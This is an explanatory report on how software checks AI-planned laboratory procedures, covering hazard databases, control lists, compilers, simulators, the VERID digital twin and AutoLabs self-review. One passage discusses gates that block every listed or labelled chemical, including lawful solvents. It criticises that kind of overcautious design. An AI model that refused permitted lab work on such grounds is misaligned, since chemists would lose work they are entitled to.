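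One major source is the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Classification and Labelling Inventory, to which companies report how they classify the substances they sell. It covers about 350,000 substances and contains seven million classifications from companies, roughly 20 per substance, according to an ECHA statement in ChemLinked's *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory* (2025). Only about 4,400 classifications are "harmonised", meaning the EU has settled on one official version.

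The companies often disagree, and most substances in the inventory have many different classifications, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from DGUV, Germany's accident insurers. Some differences are legitimate, because an impurity or a change of physical form can alter the hazard of a product sold under the same name, but others may be mistakes. EU law requires companies to make every effort to agree, according to *C&L Inventory* from the Irish regulator, HSA. ECHA planned to start publishing the companies' names in July 2026, and Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026) reports that authorities expect this to make agreement easier.

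PubChem displays the disagreement as percentages of reports, but many companies can share one notification. For one green pigment, ILPI lists 888 companies in only six notifications. If 800 of those companies had joined the same notification, a single assessment would account for 90% of the reports.

A program that uses these data must turn a mixed record into one verdict. Blocking a substance whenever any company reports a hazard will repeat that company's mistakes as false alarms, while following the majority may miss a hazard that only one careful company found. Two lookups of the same substance in PubChem can also return different hazards. Revvity Signals, which makes electronic laboratory notebooks, tells customers that its software can show more hazards than PubChem does because PubChem displays only preferred entries by default, while the notebook retrieves them all.

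### What a missing record means

PubChem already held more than 90 million compounds in 2017, according to *PubChem LCSS Update* (2017) from DCHAS, the American Chemical Society's health and safety division. ECHA's 350,000 substances are equal to about 0.4% of that number. This is only a rough guide to coverage, since PubChem has other sources of safety data and some of ECHA's substances are mixtures, but it shows that the gap is large. DCHAS (2023) confirms that some PubChem records have no GHS codes.

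Companies report what they sell, so hazard databases have plenty of data on common solvents and none on a molecule that an agent has just designed. The lookup is therefore least informative about the compounds that chemists also know least about.

A missing warning is ambiguous too. GHS has five categories for acute toxicity, from most to least severe, but none that means "non-toxic", as *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations, molecular and protein target descriptors* points out. An absent toxicity category may mean that tests found little danger, or that nobody tested the substance.

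Software can avoid treating missing data as evidence of safety. Glama's *Get Compound Safety*, a directory entry for a PubChem tool that agents can call, lists an output named `hasData`, which reports whether any GHS data exist. A gate could pass a substance only if `hasData` is true and the record contains no relevant hazard, and send every substance without data to a chemist. ChemCrow's "not known to be explosive" didn't distinguish between a substance with no data and one whose record lists no relevant hazard. But `hasData` can be true even if nobody has tested the substance for explosive properties, because data on skin irritation are enough to make it true.

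### Bleach and ammonia

Even complete data on each substance would not show what happens when someone mixes them. Household bleach is a solution of sodium hypochlorite, and many cleaning products contain ammonia. Both substances can irritate or burn, but people use them safely every day. Mixed together, they give off chloramines, which are toxic to breathe. Neither sodium hypochlorite nor ammonia is on the Convention's schedules or the Australia Group's precursor list, and neither is an explosive, so ControlledChemicalCheck and ExplosiveCheck would pass both without warning about the mixture.

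The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) offers a tool for this problem called CAMEO Chemicals, a database that emergency planners and responders use widely, according to EPA's *CAMEO Chemicals Software*. The user adds sodium hypochlorite solution (bleach) and ammonia to the MyChemicals list. NOAA has assigned each substance in the database to one or more reactive groups, which NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* defines as chemicals that react similarly because they have similar structures. The software then looks up the predicted hazards for each pairing of a group from the first substance with a group from the second. A correct prediction for bleach and ammonia has to include toxic gas.

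Grouping the chemicals makes the task manageable. An older leaflet, NOAA's *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*, lists the database's size as more than 6,000 chemicals, which form about 18 million pairs, far too many for experts to assess one by one. The 68 groups form only 2,278 pairs of different groups, plus 68 pairings of a group with itself. Grouping makes predictions less precise, because a prediction for a group may not fit every member.

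The tool has other limits that matter for an agent:

- It works on pairs. A hazard that needs three ingredients may not appear in any of them.
- NOAA states that the model does not predict catalytic interactions, in which a small amount of one substance speeds up a reaction of others. Catalysts are common in synthesis.
- It predicts possible results of accidental mixing. A chemist who runs a synthesis wants the ingredients to react, so the tool may well warn about the intended reaction. In the DEET run, a warning about heat and hydrogen chloride would have been accurate but no reason to cancel.

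If an agent adds bleach to a container at ten o'clock and ammonia at eleven, a program that checks each command separately will not detect the combination, so the tool needs a monitor that tracks what each container already holds.

### Heat, quantity and confinement

Sometimes one substance is enough, and the danger comes from how the laboratory handles it. PubChem cautions users that risks also arise from changes in quantity and concentration, from new chemicals that form during the work, and from sources of energy. PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* contains several warnings that depend on such conditions:

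| Condition | Warning | GHS class |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Heating may cause an explosion (H240) | Self-reactive substances; organic peroxides |
| Quantity | Self-heating in large quantities (H252) | Self-heating substances |
| Pressure or heat | May react explosively even without air (H231) | Flammable gases |
| Loss of a stabilising ingredient | Higher risk of explosion (H206) | Desensitized explosives |

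None of these belongs to the class called "Explosives", so a program that checks only that class would miss all four. GHS has also changed the codes within that class. It now marks H200 to H203 as obsolete and uses H209 to H211 for explosives, but the old codes are still in circulation, so a program needs to recognise both sets.

Quantity matters because a reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it mainly through its surface. Doubling every dimension of a vessel gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface. Each square centimetre must carry away twice the heat, so a reaction that stays cool in a small flask can overheat in a large one. Confinement adds to the danger because gas that would escape from an open flask builds up pressure in a sealed one. GHS includes an instruction to avoid heating desensitized explosives under confinement.

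A lookup that receives only a name can't show whether any of these conditions will occur. A program could do better by comparing the record with the plan, for example by stopping any procedure that heats a substance with code H240. This simple rule needs no language model, but it does need the planned temperature, and ChemCrow's hazard tools received only the substance.

### Lawful uses of dangerous substances

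A strict lookup can also block legitimate work. Ethanol has code H225, "Highly Flammable liquid and vapor", so a rule that refused every substance with a GHS warning would ban hand sanitiser and most of a chemist's solvents. Refusing every chemical on a control list would cause a similar problem, because the criteria for Schedule 3 explicitly allow for chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities, and the treaty doesn't prohibit their use for peaceful purposes.

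The Australia Group's lists govern exports, so they are an even rougher guide to what a laboratory may do in its own building. Even for exports, a match usually doesn't settle whether the trade is allowed, because national officials weigh each licence application and members have agreed not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. An agent that stops permanently at every match therefore applies a stricter rule than the governments that wrote the lists do.

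Better matching can make this worse, because a tool that recognises whole families of chemicals will also flag more lawful work. A gate based on the schedules could be more proportionate. It could refuse Schedule 1 chemicals outright, since by definition they have little or no peaceful use, and hold a Schedule 3 match until a named person has confirmed the purpose, the quantity and any licence. The few laboratories permitted to handle Schedule 1 chemicals would need a separate procedure.

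## Compilers, simulators and digital twins: checking that a procedure can run

A feasibility check needs the whole procedure, in order, with its amounts and equipment, while a hazard lookup needs only the name of a substance. A compiler translates a written procedure into machine commands and rejects whatever it can't translate. A simulator runs the commands on a software model of the machine. A digital twin is a model that is updated to match a real laboratory, so a test can start from what is currently on the bench.

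If a procedure passes a check by a compiler, simulator or digital twin, the machine can probably run it. The procedure may still be dangerous, or it may run perfectly and produce a worthless measurement. Most published success rates measure only whether the procedure runs, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence that it is safe or that its results are useful.

### CLAIRify and its grammar rules

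In early 2023, developers were still struggling to get a model to write anything a laboratory machine would accept. Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Errors are Useful Prompts*, had GPT-3 translate ordinary instructions into XDL, the chemical description language. An XDL file lists the hardware and reagents for an experiment and then gives its steps in order. A bench-sized version of the dye request might contain these steps:

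```
<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="water" volume="90 ml"/>
<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="blue dye" volume="10 ml"/>
<HeatChill vessel="beaker" temp="50 °C" time="10 min"/>
```

Their system, CLAIRify, passed each draft to a verifier, an ordinary program with fixed rules. It checked that:

- the file was valid XML, the general markup format that XDL uses;
- every action existed in XDL;
- every action had its required properties, and XDL allowed any optional ones;
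- every vessel and reagent in the steps appeared in the file's own lists and, if the user had supplied a list of available equipment, in that list too.

If the verifier found errors, GPT-3 received its draft back with a list of them and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

In a test on 108 published procedures for making organic compounds, CLAIRify produced a valid plan for 105, and SynthReader, an older translator that works by matching patterns in the text, did so for 92. On 40 simple experiments with edible household ingredients, CLAIRify produced valid plans for all 40 and SynthReader for none. Chemists who compared the two programs' plans for the 108 procedures preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and rated the other 20 about equal.

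Nearly all the errors in the larger set were grammatical. Of the verifier's 642 error messages, 306 concerned a missing property and only 15 an item that wasn't on a list. The verifier could compare a plan with a laboratory only if it had a description of the laboratory, and the researchers supplied no equipment list for these procedures, so even those 15 messages meant only that a plan was inconsistent with itself. They did supply a list for the household experiments, where 47 of the 116 messages concerned an unlisted item, the largest group.

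A test on ten other procedures shows why the error list mattered. GPT-3 never reached a valid plan when it got its draft back with only the message that it was wrong and needed fixing. Without the draft, it succeeded in 30% of cases with the latest error list and in 50% with the errors from all earlier rounds. It succeeded every time when it had both the draft and its errors. Ten procedures is a small sample, but the difference between 0 and 100% is unlikely to be due to luck. GPT-3 evidently couldn't find these mistakes by rereading, but it could fix them once a program had pointed them out.

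Current models write unfamiliar formats far better than GPT-3 did, so the pass rates are out of date. A better model doesn't change what the verifier misses, because that depends on the verifier's rules. The verifier accepted `temp="boiling point"` and `time="until it becomes white"`, which no heater can act on. Since it accepted words as a temperature, it would presumably have accepted 5,000 °C. It also passed plans that reused a vessel without washing it.

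One plan that Skreta and colleagues present as a good result loses two precautions that chemists commonly use to keep a reaction from overheating. The original procedure cools a solution of m-CPBA, an oxidising agent, to 0 °C and then adds a second solution drop by drop. CLAIRify's version cools the second vessel while it is still empty, fills it, and pours its contents into the uncooled m-CPBA in a single transfer. The consequences would probably be mild with only 200 mg of the oxidant, but the verifier has no rules about quantity, so the same plan with 200 g would presumably have passed too.

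The team ran only three of the household experiments on a real robot arm. The robot mixed red cabbage juice with vinegar in one and with baking soda in another, and made lemonade in the third. A separate camera-based planner computed the arm's movements. The choice of ingredients was the main protection against chemical accidents.

### GPT-4 and the Opentrons simulator

At about the same time, *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (Inagaki, Kato and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar loop with a robot maker's own simulator. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote Python scripts for the Opentrons OT-2 robot. Each script ran in the simulator, and any error message went back to the model, for up to five rounds. The task was to replace the liquid medium in which human cells grow. Some prompts spelled out every step and named the exact plates,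 while others gave only the goal and general descriptions such as "6 well plate".

| Model | Prompt | Passed in round 1 | Passed within 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Every step | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | Every step | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Goal only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4 | Goal only | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Some of GPT-4's sessions failed only because OpenAI's service was busy. Excluding those, Inagaki and colleagues put its final success rates at 100% and 92%. The feedback clearly helped. On the detailed prompt, GPT-3.5's running total of successes rose from zero in the first round to one, two, four and finally five.

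As with CLAIRify, much of that help was with syntax. In ten sessions with the detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 made 38 errors. Nineteen were Python syntax errors, and six came from a mismatch between software versions. Only five belonged to the class that Inagaki and colleagues define as correct programs for infeasible experiments.

A "success" in the table is a script that finished in the simulator without an error. This definition is seriously flawed because a script can pass without carrying out the experiment. That happened with a longer procedure the researchers also gave the system, a test of whether cells survive exposure to a substance. When they read the script, they found that it had merely avoided the errors. A script that does nothing would presumably pass too. ChemCrow's repair loop has the same weakness.

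GPT-4 also made some sensible scientific choices without the simulator's help. The goal-only prompt mentioned two liquids, PBS and D-MEM, without explaining their roles. GPT-4 used PBS, a salt solution, to wash the cells and D-MEM as the fresh medium. Only someone who knows cell culture can tell that this is right, because the robot can pipette the liquids in the reverse order just as easily.

More recent work uses the simulator as one check among several. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set up an experiment to make cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. The agent queried the equipment for the deck layout, the pipettes and the remaining tips. It then wrote a script of 236 commands for an OT-2 robot and ran it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version. After review, the system recorded the script's hash,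 a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the script. A gateway in front of the robot would reject a script with a different hash.

ChemCrow had no such lock between the plan it checked and the procedure its robot ran. A hash ensures that the robot runs the file that passed, but it doesn't improve the review, so the approved file can still contain errors that the simulator can't represent. For example, a simulation of pipette movements would not distinguish toxic cadmium compounds from food dye.

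### Tens of thousands of designs

The protein project of OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks was far larger, with more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or about 165 a day. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* calls the speed at which the model could design and revise experiments "unprecedented". Nobody could give that many designs the attention that ChemCrow's user gave to a single synthesis, so software has to do most of the checking at this scale.

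Technicians still work among the machines in Ginkgo's laboratory, and some checking may happen there too. The project is good evidence of throughput, but the number of completed experiments is not evidence of how often the checks miss faulty procedures or reject sound ones.

### VERID: testing against the current state of the bench

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, have laboratory robots test them, and use the results in the next design. It links to a paper, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, on VERID (VERified Infrastructure for Discovery Laboratories), the software between the agent and the machines.

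VERID keeps a record of everything on the robot's deck, arranged by what contains what. A well belongs to a plate, for instance, and a lid on the plate blocks access to the well. The record includes each well's contents, volume and liquid height, the location of the robot arm and other equipment, and the stock of pipette tips. An agent can query it before writing a plan. It submits the plan in command blocks, each covering one stage of the experiment, and every block goes through the same gate:

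1. The controller copies the current record.
2. It runs the block on the copy, skipping quickly through any waiting time.
3. If a step breaks a rule, the block doesn't run, and the agent can revise it.
4. If the block passes, the robot runs it, and data from the machines update the real record.

Under the rules, the software checks for collisions by comparing the size and path of the moving parts with the shape of any obstacles. It checks for dry aspiration, where a pipette sucks up air, by comparing the requested volume with what the well still contains. Mismatched containers show up as an overflow, a lid in the way, or tips that don't fit.

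In one test, the agent tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once. The simulator rejected the command because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and took its samples in two passes of four. The original command was valid code, and a reviewer with only the text of the plan would need both measurements to notice that the trough was 0.8 mm too short.

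The same record can also help prevent errors. The agent had to adjust 12 ml of each dye to a target strength in troughs that hold 15.7 ml. That left room for 3.7 ml of water, enough to dilute the dye by a factor of about 1.3. The stocks might have been more than 1.3 times the target strength, so the agent planned to measure each one first and remove some dye before diluting.

### Keeping count of a well

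The dry-aspiration check keeps a running total of the liquid in each well. Suppose well A1 contains the 100 microlitres of diluted dye from the earlier example, and the agent wants to move 40 microlitres into each of three other wells. A program that checked each command separately against the 100 microlitres in the plan's opening description would miss the shortfall. With a running total, only 20 microlitres remain after two transfers, which is too little for the third.

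| Command | Checked alone | In A1 before | In A1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 40 µl to B1 | 40 ≤ 100, pass | 100 | 60 |
| Move 40 µl to B2 | 40 ≤ 100, pass | 60 | 20 |
| Move 40 µl to B3 | 40 ≤ 100, pass | 20 | −20, refuse |

Without the ledger, the third transfer would deliver at most 20 microlitres of dye and make up the rest with air. The robot might not report an error, and the result in B3 would just look odd.

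In general, if a well contains $V$ and the next command removes $a$ and adds $d$, the new volume is

$$V' = V - a + d$$

and the gate requires $V'$ to lie between a minimum $m$ and the well's capacity. The choice of $m$ matters. With $m = 0$, the agent could revise its plan to three transfers of 33 microlitres, which would leave a single microlitre at the bottom, and the ledger would pass it. A real pipette would probably suck in air. Agents using VERID ran into this problem when they had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures. They noticed larger scatter between repeated measurements, traced part of it to air bubbles from nearly empty wells, and set a minimum volume to leave behind. With $m = 10$, the three transfers in the example could be at most 30 microlitres each.

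The ledger also has to carry over from one program to the next. If the first two transfers happen in the morning and the third in a separate script after lunch, a simulator that starts afresh will treat A1 as full again. PyLabRobot, the open-source software on which Google's team built VERID, tracks volumes and tips within a single script. VERID keeps the ledger on a server across scripts and faults. When a communication failure interrupted a run on its fourth dye, the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three.

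### When the record is wrong

A ledger can show the wrong volume for a well even when its arithmetic is correct. If 12 microlitres of the dye evaporate while the plate is warm, A1 contains 88 microlitres but the ledger still shows 100. Three transfers of 30 microlitres would then pass the check, but the well would run out during the third.

How well a twin avoids this depends on where its information comes from. RAINBOT, a low-cost pipetting robot, has a simple twin that runs in a web browser. According to *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), the twin shows what the software told the robot to do. A webcam records the carriage's true position so that someone can compare the two.

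People can also introduce a mismatch before the run begins, because on many machines they still place the plates and tips by hand. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) uses a webcam outside an Opentrons robot to verify that the deck matches the intended experiment. The system works independently of the robot's controller and doesn't stop a run, so it isn't a gate. *AEGIS* (Setty, 2026) combines validating the procedure beforehand with monitoring the run. Cameras have trouble detecting clear water in a clear tip.

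Physical contact is harder to model than volume. Bai and colleagues found that when the robot carried a plate across the room, it could often use movements planned in the digital twin without adjustment. Grasping the plate or inserting it into an instrument required millimetre precision, which small errors in the model prevented, so the agent had to practise those steps on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors.

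VERID's published tests include two faults that its gate did not catch. The first occurred in an 11-step dilution of dye, in which each step was meant to halve the concentration. The agent used the default setting, which put the pipette tips at the bottom of the wells. Every transfer had the correct volume, but the dye stayed concentrated near the bottom, so about 70% of it went on to the next well instead of 50%. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the sample only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. Over 11 steps, that is a dilution of roughly 40- to 90-fold instead of the planned 2,048-fold ($2^{11}$).

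The agent saw the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then found the cause in the side-view video, which also showed some tips pressed flat against the bottom and partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing up and down through the liquid brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99 per step.

The second fault arose because the agent had responded to the 0.8 mm refusal by mixing the trough with only seven of the eight tips. The eighth tip was still dry when sampling began, and its readings later came out 28 to 47% lower than the others, as if that channel were broken. The agent designed a test that left the first tip out of the mixing instead of the eighth, and the low readings moved to the first channel. The eighth channel's readings had been correct, and the other seven were too high because concentrated dye had coated the insides of the mixing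 tips and washed out into the samples, adding 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12.

The revised plan was feasible, and it introduced an uneven error into the data. The refused plan might have made the error harder to detect. If all eight tips could have mixed the dye, all eight would presumably have carried too much of it, with no odd channel to alert the agent.

Google's tests provide little evidence about safety. The three case studies used only water and food colouring, so they included no combination that VERID's table of incompatible chemicals would flag. Screening for attempts to make dangerous DNA is described as a future extension.

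### Experiments that ran and were wrong

A project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one shows that a workable but mistaken plan can use up hundreds of experiments. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a search for a reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two building blocks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's model, Maria, planned 384 experiments together, and chemists adjusted the plan. Robots carried out the experiments, but the nitrogen atom was not removed.

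Chemists later found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, a problem neither they nor the AI had identified beforehand. One experiment that omitted one of the two had worked. After the team replaced that ingredient and changed other conditions, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. A table of dangerous combinations might not have helped, because such tables list pairs that burn or give off toxic gas, and two ingredients can spoil a synthesis without doing either.

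That failure was obvious, but a false success is harder to spot. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers asked whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts. A model of the laboratory can't show whether a material is new, because it doesn't contain a record of what other people have already made.

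Google's agents also had a false success while searching for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on Google's announcement, the system at one point mistakenly identified a molecule as an improvement. A control that it then added showed that the molecule did not really recognise the target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

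The report doesn't describe the control. A common one is to repeat the test without the target protein. If the signal remains, the molecule is sticking to something else, such as the plastic of the well, and the apparent hit is false. VERID's checks on tips, volumes and containers could not have revealed this, because the robot can perform both versions of the experiment equally easily.

A software gate could enforce part of this by rejecting any binding test that lacks control wells without the target, much as it rejects a transfer from an empty well. It would catch a missing control but not a badly chosen one. 张 reports that Google still regards the system as a research prototype, and that scientists review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

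## AutoLabs: a language model reviewing its own protocol

VERID blocks a transfer when it calculates that a well would run dry. AutoLabs, the self-checking agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), uses a language model for that sort of check. PNNL's team also measured what the self-check adds by running the system with various parts removed, a test called an ablation.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, an automated workstation made by Unchained Labs. The machine can mix, heat, stir and filter samples, and PNNL (2026) estimates that it lets researchers do five to ten times more experiments than would be practical by hand.

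### From a request to a robot file

The user talks to a supervisor agent, which hands the work to five sub-agents:

- **Understand and Refine** restates the experiment and asks about anything ambiguous.
- **Chemical Calculations** works out the amounts.
- **Vial Arrangement** decides which chemicals go into which vials.
- **Processing Steps** adds heating, stirring and waiting.
- **Final Steps** writes the protocol in a fixed format, with a value for each vial.

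The self-check comes next. The program starts it whenever it detects a finished protocol, so the model can't skip it, whereas GPT-4 could skip ChemCrow's hazard lookups. But the self-check can only edit the protocol, not reject it, so it outputs a protocol however bad the plan is. The user then chooses hardware options such as pipette tip size, ordinary code translates the protocol into Big Kahuna's file format, and a person reviews it before the robot runs.

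AutoLabs began as a single agent. Panapitiya told R&D World that the team divided it up because the model lost track of its instructions as a conversation grew longer.

That is a serious weakness here, because the instructions contain the machine's limits. *AutoLabs*, an earlier preprint of the paper (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), includes the full prompt, which tells the model to heat only between 25 and 180 °C, stir at no more than 700 rpm, fill each vial to between 10 and 80% of its volume, and cap vials before heating them. A few lines of code could enforce the first three rules. AutoLabs relies on the prompt instead, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee compliance".

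The calculations are closer to an external check. The agent can call four Python functions, one of which converts moles into a volume:

$$V = \frac{n \times M}{\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of moles, $M$ the molecular weight and $\rho$ the density. For 0.5 millimoles of benzaldehyde, the mass is 0.5 × 106.12 = 53.06 mg, and dividing by 1.045 mg per microlitre gives a volume of 50.8 microlitres. The arithmetic is reliable, but its inputs may be wrong. Panapitiya and colleagues write in their main text that the functions take molecular weights from a curated database built from PubChem, but their methods section says that a language model supplies them. In either case, a language model supplies the density. If that density is 10% too low, the robot will add 11% too much.

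### One wrong dose, two reviews

The second of the team's five test experiments is to prepare battery electrolytes. Each vial should contain a lithium salt and 500 microlitres of liquid, with between 0 and 1% ethylene carbonate. According to the request, the ethylene carbonate comes as a 1% solution in propylene carbonate, which is also the solvent.

For a vial at 0.4%, the correct dose is 0.4/1 × 500 = 200 microlitres of the 1% solution, plus 300 microlitres of plain solvent. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models in the study, tended to treat the 1% solution as pure ethylene carbonate. It would then calculate the dose as 0.4% of 500, or 2 microlitres, plus 498 microlitres of solvent. The vial would end up with 0.004% ethylene carbonate, a hundredth of what the chemist wanted.

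In the **guided self-check**, seven functions run one after another, and each has the model look for one kind of fault. Applied to this protocol, they would go roughly as follows:

| Item | What the model checks | The faulty dose |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | As few steps as possible for each chemical | Passes |
| Units | Milligrams for solids, microlitres for liquids | Passes |
| Delays | Enough time to heat, stir or shake | Passes |
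| Plates | Layout matches the vial size | Passes |
| Solvents | Solvent volumes are correct | Might fail |
| Transfers | Source and destination are clear | Not relevant |
| Additions | Each addition has the right form and tags | Passes |

Only the solvent item gives the model a reason to check the dose, and even then the volumes add up (2 + 498 = 500). To catch a dosing error, the model would have to recheck its original reading of "1%".

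In the **unguided self-check**, the reviewer is always o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It receives the prompt, the whole conversation and the protocol, and looks for any mistake. It then returns a decision on whether to change the protocol, its reasons and a corrected version. This repeats until it finds nothing to change, up to five times. The reviewer has a good chance of catching this error because the prompt includes a rule against treating a chemical in a pre-mixed solution as if it were pure. It should change 2 and 498 to 200 and 300. GPT-4o evidently made the mistake with the same rule in its instructions, unless the team added the rule later.

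An external check would not necessarily do better. The volume fits the vial, so a ledger like VERID's would pass the faulty protocol. Code could calculate the final concentration and compare it with the 0.4% in the request, but it would need the strength of the stock solution. If the model that misread the sentence also filled in that number, the faulty protocol would pass this check too.

Something similar happened in another experiment, when the agent used a Python function to calculate the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution. The correct concentration is 14.73 moles per litre, so a 1-millilitre sample at 3 moles per litre needs 204 microlitres of the solution. The agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the function returned the wrong concentration. If the function assumed pure ammonia at the same density, the calculated volume would have been 57 microlitres, leaving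 the sample at 0.84 moles per litre. As with ChemCrow's explosives lookup on DEET, the tool accepted a bad input without a warning.

### How the team scored a protocol

The team wrote a reference protocol for each experiment and compared AutoLabs' output with it. For the steps they used the F1 score. If AutoLabs writes $g$ steps, the reference has $r$, and $m$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + r}$$

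Suppose the reference has 17 steps, and AutoLabs omits both stirring commands and the final return to 25 °C but adds two needless steps. Then $m$ = 14, $g$ = 16, and the F1 score is 28/33, or 0.85. The best configuration in the study averaged about 0.87. A protocol can therefore score in that range and still leave the plate hot, an omission that lowers the score about as much as a redundant addition of water would.

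For the amounts, they used the normalised root-mean-square error (nRMSE). This is the square root of the mean squared difference between the generated and reference amounts, calculated over every chemical in every vial and divided by the range of the reference amounts. A score of zero means the amounts match exactly. The faulty electrolyte protocol, with the same misreading in all the vials, would score 0.38.

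This measure gives little weight to errors in ingredients that matter in small quantities. In Experiment 4, each vial gets 100 microlitres of dilute sulfuric acid as a catalyst, while the largest water addition is 1,792 microlitres. Doubling the acid in all 24 vials, and cutting the water to make room, would score only 0.026, close to the best configuration's average of about 0.03.

The reference protocols aren't perfect either. Experiment 4 calls for a total volume of 2 millilitres, but the reference for one vial combines 651 mg of solid benzoic acid with 2 millilitres of liquid. The solid would take up about another half a millilitre. The AutoLabs prompt includes an instruction to allow for the volume of every ingredient, so a model that followed it here would lose marks.

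### What each component changed

The five experiments were, in order, a set of calibration samples, the electrolytes, a synthesis with ammonia, a set of reactions between acids and alcohols on two plates, and a timed version of those reactions. The team tested five arrangements: a single agent with GPT-4o or o3-mini, the full set of agents with either model throughout, and the full set with only Understand and Refine using o3-mini. They ran each arrangement without tools or checks, with tools alone, with tools and the guided check, and with tools and the unguided check. Ten runs of each of these 20 configurations on every experiment produced 1,000 protocols. A script answered the agents' questions with "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

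| Component | Steps (F1, higher is better) | Amounts (nRMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini throughout, single agent | 0.785 → 0.814 | 75% lower |
| o3-mini throughout, several agents | Averaged 0.80 | 83% lower |
| o3-mini in one of several agents | Averaged 0.86 | 48% lower |
| Tools alone | No overall figure | Better in Experiments 4 and 5, worse in 3 |
| Tools and guided check | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.044 → 0.016 |
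| Tools and unguided check | Lower than with neither | 37% lower for a single GPT-4o agent, over 50% for the rest |
| Retrieval alone | Up 0.044 | No change on average |
| Retrieval with tools and guided check | Down 0.024 | 0.016 → 0.044 |

The figures for the guided check are averages from the retrieval test's tables, which covered only the arrangement with o3-mini in one agent. They fit poorly with the paper's other results. That arrangement averaged 0.09 on amounts across its four versions, which is hard to reconcile with 0.044 for the version with no extras. The guided-check figures may come from separate runs, so they are a rough guide at best.

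The choice of model affected the accuracy of the amounts most. In Experiment 4, a single agent's error fell from 0.25 with GPT-4o to 0.10 with o3-mini. Both models are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer ones.

Retrieval gave three similar procedures, already validated by the laboratory, to Understand and Refine. This helped the plain version a little but hurt the version with tools and a guided check. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

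In the same tables, a small average error may reflect an occasional large mistake. That would worry a laboratory more than a protocol that is always slightly off. For the electrolytes, the version without tools or checks had a mean error of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04. Ten runs would give exactly those figures if nine were perfect and one made the hundredfold mistake described above. When the team added retrieval to the version with tools and a guided check, the mean error was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05, which fits two bad runs in ten. Other errors could produce the same numbers.

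### Was it the question or the reviewer?

Panapitiya and colleagues conclude that guided checks are better for steps and unguided checks for amounts. The evidence on amounts is weaker than it looks, because in configurations where GPT-4o wrote the protocol, the unguided check brought in o3-mini, which was much better at calculating amounts. The improvement may come mostly from the stronger reviewer rather than the open-ended question. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer's reasoning ability probably played a decisive role. When o3-mini did all the work, a configuration with the guided check had the lowest error on amounts.

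The unguided check's main fault points the same way. It tended to split one addition of water into several, which wastes time without changing the total. Panapitiya and colleagues counted these extra steps in Experiment 5 for the multi-agent versions:

| | o3-mini in one agent | o3-mini throughout |
|---|---|---|
| No tools or check | 0 | 26 |
| Tools | 0 | 24 |
| Tools and guided check | 0 | 6 |
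| Tools and unguided check | 26 | 24 |

In the left-hand column the unguided check seems to have caused the problem. In the right-hand column the extra steps were there from the start, because o3-mini also split its water additions when it wrote the protocol. This looks like a habit of the model. (One sentence in both versions of the paper blames the guided check for the 26 in the left-hand column, but the table and a later passage in the journal version blame the unguided one.)

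The drop from 24 to 6 is better evidence for the guided check. o3-mini wrote both sets of protocols, and the guided check included a specific instruction to use as few steps as possible. The prompt already had a similar instruction, which o3-mini had apparently not followed. Repeating it on its own at the end seems to have helped.

### What the ablation left out

The team never tested a self-check without tools:

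| | No self-check | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tools** | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Tools** | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Comparing the cells in the bottom row shows what a check adds to a system that already has tools. It doesn't show whether the check would work as well without tools, or whether a good check makes tools unnecessary. In the results table, the percentages for the unguided check are relative to the top left cell, so they include whatever the tools contributed.

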